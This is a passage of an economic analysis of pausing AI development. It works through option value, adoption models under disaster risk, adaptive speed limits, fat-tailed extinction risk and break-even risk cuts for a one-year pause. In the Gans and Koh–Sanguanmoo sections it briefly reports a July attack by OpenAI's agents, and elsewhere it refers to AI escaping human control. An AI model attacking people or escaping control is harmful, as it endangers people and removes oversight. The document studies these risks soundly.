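Competition limits how long any pause can last. Bostrom puts the leading developer's lead at a few months, so that developer could not safely take even his 1.3-year pause alone. Rivals would have to agree to stop too, and the longer the agreement lasts, the harder it becomes to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that the time a rival would need to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to less than six after two years, because both sides' computing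 power keeps growing.

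## Waiting to learn about harm that cannot be undone

Waiting lowers the risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer. It can also be worthwhile even if AI gets no safer, as long as people find out during the wait whether it is dangerous. If it is, they can decide not to deploy it. Deploying now gives up that choice, because nobody can undo an extinction. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

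### A two-period example

Suppose again that a year has a utility of 10 without AI and 12 with safe AI, and that each year counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. An endless future is then worth 1,000 without AI and 1,200 with safe AI. The AI has a 10% chance of being lethal, in which case deploying it kills everyone at once.

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080. Waiting a year and then deploying regardless is worth 10 + 0.99 × 1,080 = 1,079.2, so the delay alone lowers the value by 0.8 points. The loss is small partly because people live through the year of waiting even if the AI is lethal.

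Now suppose that tests during the year would expose a lethal AI half the time and would never condemn a safe one. There is then a 5% chance that people discover the danger and keep their ordinary lives, so waiting is worth

10 + 0.99 × (1,080 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 1,128.7

The option value is 49.5 points, about 60 times the cost of the delay. If p is the chance that the AI is lethal and q is the share of lethal systems that the tests expose, waiting beats deploying now when

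990 × p × q > 12 × (1 − p) − 10

| Chance that the AI is lethal | Share of lethal systems the tests must expose |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | waiting loses even with perfect tests |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 2% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

If the AI has a 20% chance of being lethal, deploying it now is worth 960, less than the 1,000 from never deploying. But waiting is worth 1,059 if the tests expose half of all lethal systems, because an AI that passed them would have an 11% chance of being lethal, which is low enough to deploy. Tests that expose less than a fifth of lethal systems would have no option value here, because the planner would refuse to deploy the AI even if it passed.

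### When time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, after which it does more harm than good. Some sectors that use it would then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that these models harm students.

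Let Q₀ and Q₁ be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, and g₀ and g₁ their growth rates. Let D be the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q₁, and m the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. If D is at least 1, the sector should use the new technology when

Q₁ − Q₀ > m × [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1) × Q₁/(ρ − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the expected permanent loss, which includes the old output and the net damage from the new technology.

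Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year and traps half of the sectors that use the technology, so m starts at 0.5%. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, so the planner gradually extends the technology from the least dangerous sectors to the most dangerous. The table shows the share of sectors that should use the technology, calculated from their formula with ρ at 4% and the old technology growing at 2%.

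| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

The faster-growing technology overtakes the old one sooner, so adoption starts earlier, but it then spreads more slowly. One reason is that its damage grows as fast as its abilities. If a trapped sector suffers a net loss of $1 this year and the discount rate is 4%, the present value of all its losses is $71 at 2.6% growth (1/(0.04 − 0.026)) and $500 at 3.8% growth. Adopting a year sooner still gains only one year's benefit. As growth approaches the discount rate, the possible loss becomes so large that adoption almost stops.

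This result is sensitive to the discount rate. If ρ is 5% instead of 4%, the $500 falls to $83, and the faster technology reaches every sector in about 32 years, compared with 36 for the slower one. The model also works only if ρ exceeds the new technology's growth rate, so it can't be applied to Jones's 10% growth at an ordinary discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

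Firms adopt too fast because they ignore the harm they do to others. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a sector whose damage would be four times its output bears only half of it. By year 30, firms would be using the slower-growing technology in 92% of sectors, while the planner would allow it in 29%. A tax on use can correct this if the rate differs by sector, because a single rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt. That order matters when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Regulators could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

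The model fits extinction less well. Keeping AI out of banks and hospitals wouldn't help if one laboratory's AI could kill everyone, and extinction doesn't get worse as AI becomes more productive.

### When people learn only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology, so they learn as much during a complete pause as under full adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with a case where people learn about harm only from real use, and so learn nothing during a pause.

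Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 a year if everyone uses it, but would also do damage of 4 a year if it turned out to be harmful. A planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt it if the chance of harm were below 25%. Now suppose that full use for a year reveals any harm, and that people can then withdraw the AI. At a 30% chance of harm, the first year has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.7, because people continue only if the AI is safe. Over the two years, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 40%.

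If people can't withdraw the AI, the planner has a reason to start small. The table shows how widely people should use AI in the first of two years, without discounting. (The 2024 draft seems to misprint two formulas, so these figures come directly from the payoffs in its model.)

| Chance of harm | Only use reveals harm, reversible | Only use reveals harm, irreversible | Lab tests reveal half of harms, irreversible |
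|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full use | full use | full use |
| 20% | full use | 67% | wait |
| 28% | full use | 43% | wait |
| 35% | full use | none | wait |

If the chance of harm is 28%, a planner who couldn't learn would refuse AI altogether, but one who can learn from use should try it in part of the economy. In the published article, Gans (2025) likewise concludes that learning from use generally favors faster adoption, especially if people can reverse that adoption.

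Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people alive to respond. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so his case for speed applies to it only if weaker systems give some warning first. The July attack by OpenAI's agents was such a warning. Warnings like this are a reason to use and study existing models, but a much weaker reason to build stronger ones quickly.

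Limited trials are a compromise between laboratory tests and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators either allow immediate release or begin with a trial and use its results to approve or withdraw the system. They find that taxes alone are not enough because regulators can't observe how dangerous developers think their systems are.

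### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. A firm can scale the technology up but can never scale it back. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale by each date and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. A pause is a special case where the cap stays fixed for a while. A pause may or may not produce useful information, and the regulator doesn't need to know exactly what the firm will learn.

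The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose itself, given the evidence it has. Suppose the cap allows a laboratory to double the scale of its models this year, but the laboratory stops at a 50% increase because of the results of its private tests. The laboratory keeps more of the gains than society does or bears less of the harm, so if stopping early is worthwhile for the laboratory, it is also worthwhile for society. If the test results are reassuring, the laboratory goes up to the cap. Society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly.

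Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a better result in the worst case than the adaptive cap. They also find that it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that firms know at least as much as the regulator and are at least as willing to take risks as society. A laboratory that feared lawsuits more than the public feared the harm might go too slowly.

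In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked. A good outcome also doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Their theorem does not determine where the limit should be or who should enforce it.

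### When nobody knows the probability

These examples assume a definite probability of harm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about the probabilities of extreme events can matter more than anything else in the calculation, including the discount rate.

The problem comes from fat tails, where outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and each further tenfold fall is a fifth as likely as the one before. With γ = 2, each further fall does about ten times as much damage. At a fifth of the probability, it adds about twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite. The total is finite only if each tenfold fall is more than ten times rarer than the last, or more than 100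 times rarer with γ = 3.

Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that fat tails can arise even when the underlying risk follows an ordinary bell curve. If people don't know how wide the curve is, they have to average over many possible widths, and the widest make extreme outcomes much more likely. In his model, people would give up an unlimited amount today for one certain unit of future consumption, for any γ above zero.

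More data can't solve the problem, because catastrophes are too rare to show up in it often. Suppose a planner thinks a yearly extinction hazard, h, of 0.1% and one of 1% are equally likely. After ten safe years, the planner should still give the higher hazard a 48% chance.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, using something like a VSL for civilization. The table shows how much this limit affects the largest share of consumption people would give up to remove the danger in the example with γ = 2.

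| Worst outcome that counts | Most they would pay |
|---|---|
| Death, with a year of life worth six years of consumption | 0.7% |
| Consumption at a thousandth of today's | 6.4% |
| Consumption at a millionth of today's | 39% |
| No limit | almost everything |

The first row counts every fall as equal to death, because this utility function assigns them all lower utility than death. The next two rows exclude any deeper falls. If a year of life is worth 10.2 years of consumption, the first answer rises to 1.1%. For extinction, the limit should be higher if the planner also counts people who would never be born.

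### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem requires more than a fat tail, and that many uncertain situations don't meet its conditions. In the example, the expected loss would be finite if each further fall were a twentieth as likely instead of a fifth.

Nordhaus also rejects the idea that any outcome is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines that people could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, they should pay that amount no matter how small the chance of a collision. He finds this conclusion unrealistic, and Weitzman's limit on losses avoids it.

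Of Nordhaus's objections, the most important for a pause is that the theorem doesn't include any policy. Suppose a pause made every fall in the example 10% less likely. The expected loss would be infinite with or without the pause, so we couldn't use it to tell whether the pause had helped. If death were the largest possible loss, the expected loss would be 10% lower with the pause. If a pause can't change the worst outcomes at all, they shouldn't affect the decision, however likely they are.

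Nordhaus also examined past economic disasters and found that their tails did not seem fat enough to produce an infinite loss. This is weaker evidence about AI because none of those disasters involved a technology that could escape human control.

### When AI could be extremely good or extremely bad

AI could also have a fat tail of gains, perhaps a small chance of making people millions of times richer. The curvature of utility, γ, determines how much each tail matters, so the gains don't simply cancel the losses.

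With γ = 2, utility has an upper bound, so gains in consumption add at most one point a year, however large or likely they are, while the expected loss can be infinite unless the planner limits it. With γ below 1, only the losses are limited. At γ = 0.5, each tenfold rise in consumption eventually multiplies utility by about 3.2. If each further rise is half as likely as the one before, the expected gain is infinite, and the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty. Under log utility, each tenfold change adds or subtracts 2.3 points, so the expected gain and loss are both finite in these examples.

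The planner can also limit both tails by treating death as the worst outcome and discounting later years. With γ = 2 and ρ at 1%, one person's future is then worth between 0 and 7/0.01 = 700 points, even if they live forever. An endless life at today's consumption is worth 600. Because the value is limited in both directions, its expected value is finite however uncertain the probabilities are.

But some outcomes could be worse than death, such as an endless life of misery. The planner would then need a limit on how bad a year can be. The VSL can't provide one, because it comes from what people pay to stay alive, not what they would pay to avoid a life worse than death.

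## A one-year pause worked out under different assumptions

Suppose an AI is ready and deploying it today carries a one-time extinction risk, δ, of 2%. A planner can deploy it now, or pause for a year and deploy it at a risk of 2% minus Δ, where Δ is the reduction from pausing. We can use the welfare function in Jones's second model to find the break-even risk cut, the smallest Δ that justifies the pause. Jones didn't make this calculation, so we calculated the results below ourselves, using his formula and starting values.

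### The break-even formula

Let R = ρ − b + m be the planner's effective discount rate, where b is the birth rate and m the death rate. For γ above 1, the total utility of a future that starts at consumption c and grows at a rate g is

U = ū/R − c^(1−γ)/((γ−1)(R + (γ−1)g))

For log utility it is

U = (ū + ln c)/R + g/R²

The pause breaks even when both options have the same expected utility:

(1 − δ) × U(AI now) = utility of the pause year + e^(−R) × (1 − δ + Δ) × U(AI a year later)

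Solving for Δ gives

Δ = [(1 − δ) × U(AI now) − utility of the pause year] / [e^(−R) × U(AI a year later)] − (1 − δ)

The R in e^(−R) is the rate before AI, because people still die at the old rate during the pause. We use Jones's values: a year of life is worth six years of consumption, growth is 2% without AI and 10% with it, m is 1%, and ρ − b is 1%.

### One case in every step

With γ = 2 and no change in life expectancy, ū is 7 and R is 2%.

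1. Deploying now gives U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.67. A 98% chance of that future is worth 334.83.
2. During a pause year, consumption grows by 2%. The year's utility, slightly discounted, is 5.95.
3. When the AI arrives a year later, consumption is 1.0202, so U = 350 − 0.9802/0.12 = 341.83. Discounted by one year, it is worth 335.06 today.
4. If the risk is still 2%, pausing is worth 5.95 + 0.98 × 335.06 = 334.31. That is 0.52 less than deploying now.
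5. Each percentage point of extra survival is worth 1% of 335.06, or 3.35. The pause therefore has to lower the risk by 0.52/3.35 = 0.16 percentage points, from 2% to 1.84%.

Here, one point of utility equals a year of today's consumption, or $40,000. The delay costs each person about $21,000, and each percentage point of survival probability is worth about $134,000.

The loss from the delay would be 0.65 points if the AI were perfectly safe. The loss is smaller at a 2% risk, mainly because a pause gives everyone one more year before the danger. That year is worth almost 6 points to people who would die at deployment, which at a 2% risk comes to about 0.12 points.

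### How the assumptions change the result

The next table repeats the calculation for four other sets of assumptions. The second column shows the loss from the delay if the risk stays at 2%, and the third shows the value of one percentage point of survival. Dividing the second by the third gives the cut in risk needed to break even.

| Assumptions | Cost of delay (points) | Value of one percentage point of survival | Break-even cut (percentage points) | Best choice if the pause cuts risk by 0.3 points |
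|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 0.52 | 3.35 | 0.16 | pause |
| Log utility | 3.76 | 5.40 | 0.70 | deploy now |
| γ = 2, AI halves the death rate | 2.77 | 4.49 | 0.62 | deploy now |
| γ = 2, ρ − b = −0.45% | 0.61 | 12.6 | 0.05 | pause |
| γ = 2, AI halves the death rate, ρ − b = −0.45% | 69 | 139 | 0.50 | deploy now |

A 2% risk is below the risk cutoff in every row, so deploying now is always better than never deploying. In the fourth row it is only just better, because the cutoff there is 2.4%.

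A one-year delay lowers consumption by 7.7% in every later year. Under log utility, this loss lowers utility by 0.08 points a year forever, which adds up to 4 points at a discount rate of 2%. With γ = 2, people are soon too rich for the loss to matter much, and with γ = 3 the break-even falls to 0.07 points.

If AI also halves the death rate, an extra 0.5% of the population dies during the pause. Each person loses a future worth about 458 points, and these losses make up roughly four-fifths of the total loss from delay. They barely depend on γ, so the break-even is still 0.55 points with γ = 3.

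A modest medical benefit is enough to reverse the decision. With γ = 2, a pause that cuts risk by 0.3 points is worth about $19,000 per person if AI has no effect on the death rate, but costs about $57,000 per person if AI halves that rate. The planner switches from pausing to deploying once AI would lower the death rate by about a sixth, from 1% to 0.84%.

### Patience and future people

Jones's two values of ρ − b can describe planners who differ in both their patience and whom they count. The 1% value can describe a planner with ρ = 1% who counts only people alive today, so b = 0. The −0.45% value can describe a planner with ρ = 0.55% who also counts births, at b = 1%. The next table separates the effects of patience and counting births for γ = 2, with break-even cuts in percentage points.

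| Who counts | ρ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the living | 1% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Only the living | 0.55% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Everyone | 1% | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Everyone | 0.55% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Both changes favor the pause, and counting births has the larger effect. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, a delay postpones only a gain in consumption, which is worth about the same to all four planners. Survival is worth almost four times as much in the last row as in the first, so a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the pause.

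If AI halves the death rate, a one-year pause has to raise humanity's chance of survival by about half a percentage point to break even, however much the planner values the future. The delay means losing 0.5% of the population, along with their descendants if the planner counts them, while extinction means losing everyone and all their descendants. Counting descendants therefore increases both losses in about the same proportion, so the break-even hardly changes.

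If births fell enough to keep the population constant, the planner in the last row would gain nothing from longer lives, and the break-even would drop from 0.50 to 0.05.

### A higher starting risk

A cut of 0.3 points removes 15% of a 2% risk but only 1.5% of a 20% risk. If AI halves the death rate and γ is 2, raising the starting risk to 20% lowers the break-even risk reduction from 0.62 points to 0.26, because a safe year before deployment is worth more when deployment is more dangerous. A pause that cuts risk by 0.3 points would be worthwhile at that starting risk.

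Safety research may also remove more percentage points when there is more risk to remove. Suppose a year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. At 2%, that is 0.2 points, enough only in the two rows of the first table that favor a pause. Once the starting risk is above about 6.2%, waiting a year beats deploying now in all five rows. (With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, the planner would refuse to deploy at that risk anyway.)

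The closest earlier calculation seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the curvature γ. Houlden (2024) added a six-month pause to Jones's first model, in which the danger builds up while the AI is in use. With 30% growth and a yearly hazard of 1%, he found that a pause lowering the hazard by 5 or 10% helped only when γ was low, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger reduction. A planner with a low γ runs the AI for decades, so a lower yearly hazard saves many expected lives. A planner with a high γ soon switches it off and gains little from making it safer. In our calculation all the risk comes at once, so every planner gets the same reduction, and the one with the lower γ loses more by waiting.

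### Dangers during the pause

The formula assumes that the pause year is safe. But existing AI models stay in use, and Bostrom points out that a pause prolongs other dangers that more advanced AI might have helped reduce. Each extra 0.1% chance of extinction during the year raises the break-even by about 0.1 percentage points.

Gan's scenario suggests how much risk models already in use could add during a pause. If we scale his hazards down so that the total risk is 2% instead of 75%, a one-year pause at the start of the 18-month period adds about 0.04 percentage points. A pause that begins 13 months in adds about 0.4 points if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime. Because that increase is larger than 0.3 points, it would be enough on its own to make a 0.3-point cut too small in every row.

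### Learning and the size of the risk cut

Bostrom notes that a pause can also deprive society of the chance to adapt to weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrive. The timing of the pause also affects how much researchers learn. At the rates in his main scenario, a one-year pause after the system exists would cut a 2% risk by 0.86 percentage points, which is enough in every row. If the pause comes before the system exists and research removes only 5% of the risk a year, the cut is 0.1 percentage points, which is enough only in the fourth row.

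Uncertainty about Δ does not change the break-even, because expected utility rises in proportion to Δ. A pause with an even chance of cutting the risk by 0.6 points or not at all is worth as much as one certain to cut it by 0.3 points. The planner needs only the average value of Δ, though nobody knows it.

Gan's paper gives a way to estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk. The value of a short pause is the protection that research adds each month, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of keeping the current model in use. With his central figures, again scaled to a 2% risk, a one-year pause at the start cuts the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. If safety research is half as productive, the cut is about 0.8 points. If it is a tenth as productive, the cut is 0.16 points, almost exactly the break-even in the first row. If research achieves nothing, the risk rises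 by 0.04 points. A pause would at least break even in every row if research were at least 45% as productive as in the central case, though the central case is itself a judgment.

### Rivals who keep building

Of the factors left out of this calculation, rivals who do not pause could raise the break-even most. Suppose there is a chance q that a rival deploys a similar AI as soon as the pause begins. If the rival's AI is just as safe and its benefits reach everyone, the pause changes nothing when the rival deploys, because people get the same AI at the same risk. The break-even for a pause that holds is therefore unaffected.

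But work could move to less scrupulous developers, as Bostrom warns. If the rival's AI is more dangerous by x percentage points, the break-even rises by about

x × q/(1 − q)

If q is 25% and the rival's AI carries a 4% risk instead of 2%, the break-even rises by almost 0.7 points. In the first row it goes from 0.16 to 0.84, and no row is below 0.7. If a pause would otherwise cut the risk by 0.3 points, a 7% chance of such a rival is enough to reverse the decision in the first row, and an 11% chance in the fourth.

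How likely this is depends on the leader's advantage. In Gan's paper on agreements, a rival that starts six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up, because it can copy less as the gap closes. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, so a leader that paused alone for a year would be behind for more than half of it.

In Gan's main case, a one-year pause by the leading country lowers the risk almost as much when its rival keeps building as when both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI for defense. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, even a two-year pause by both leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe,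 compared with 7% under the first assumption. The rival in this scenario learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed, so an agreement that also required it to do more safety research could remove much of the remaining danger.
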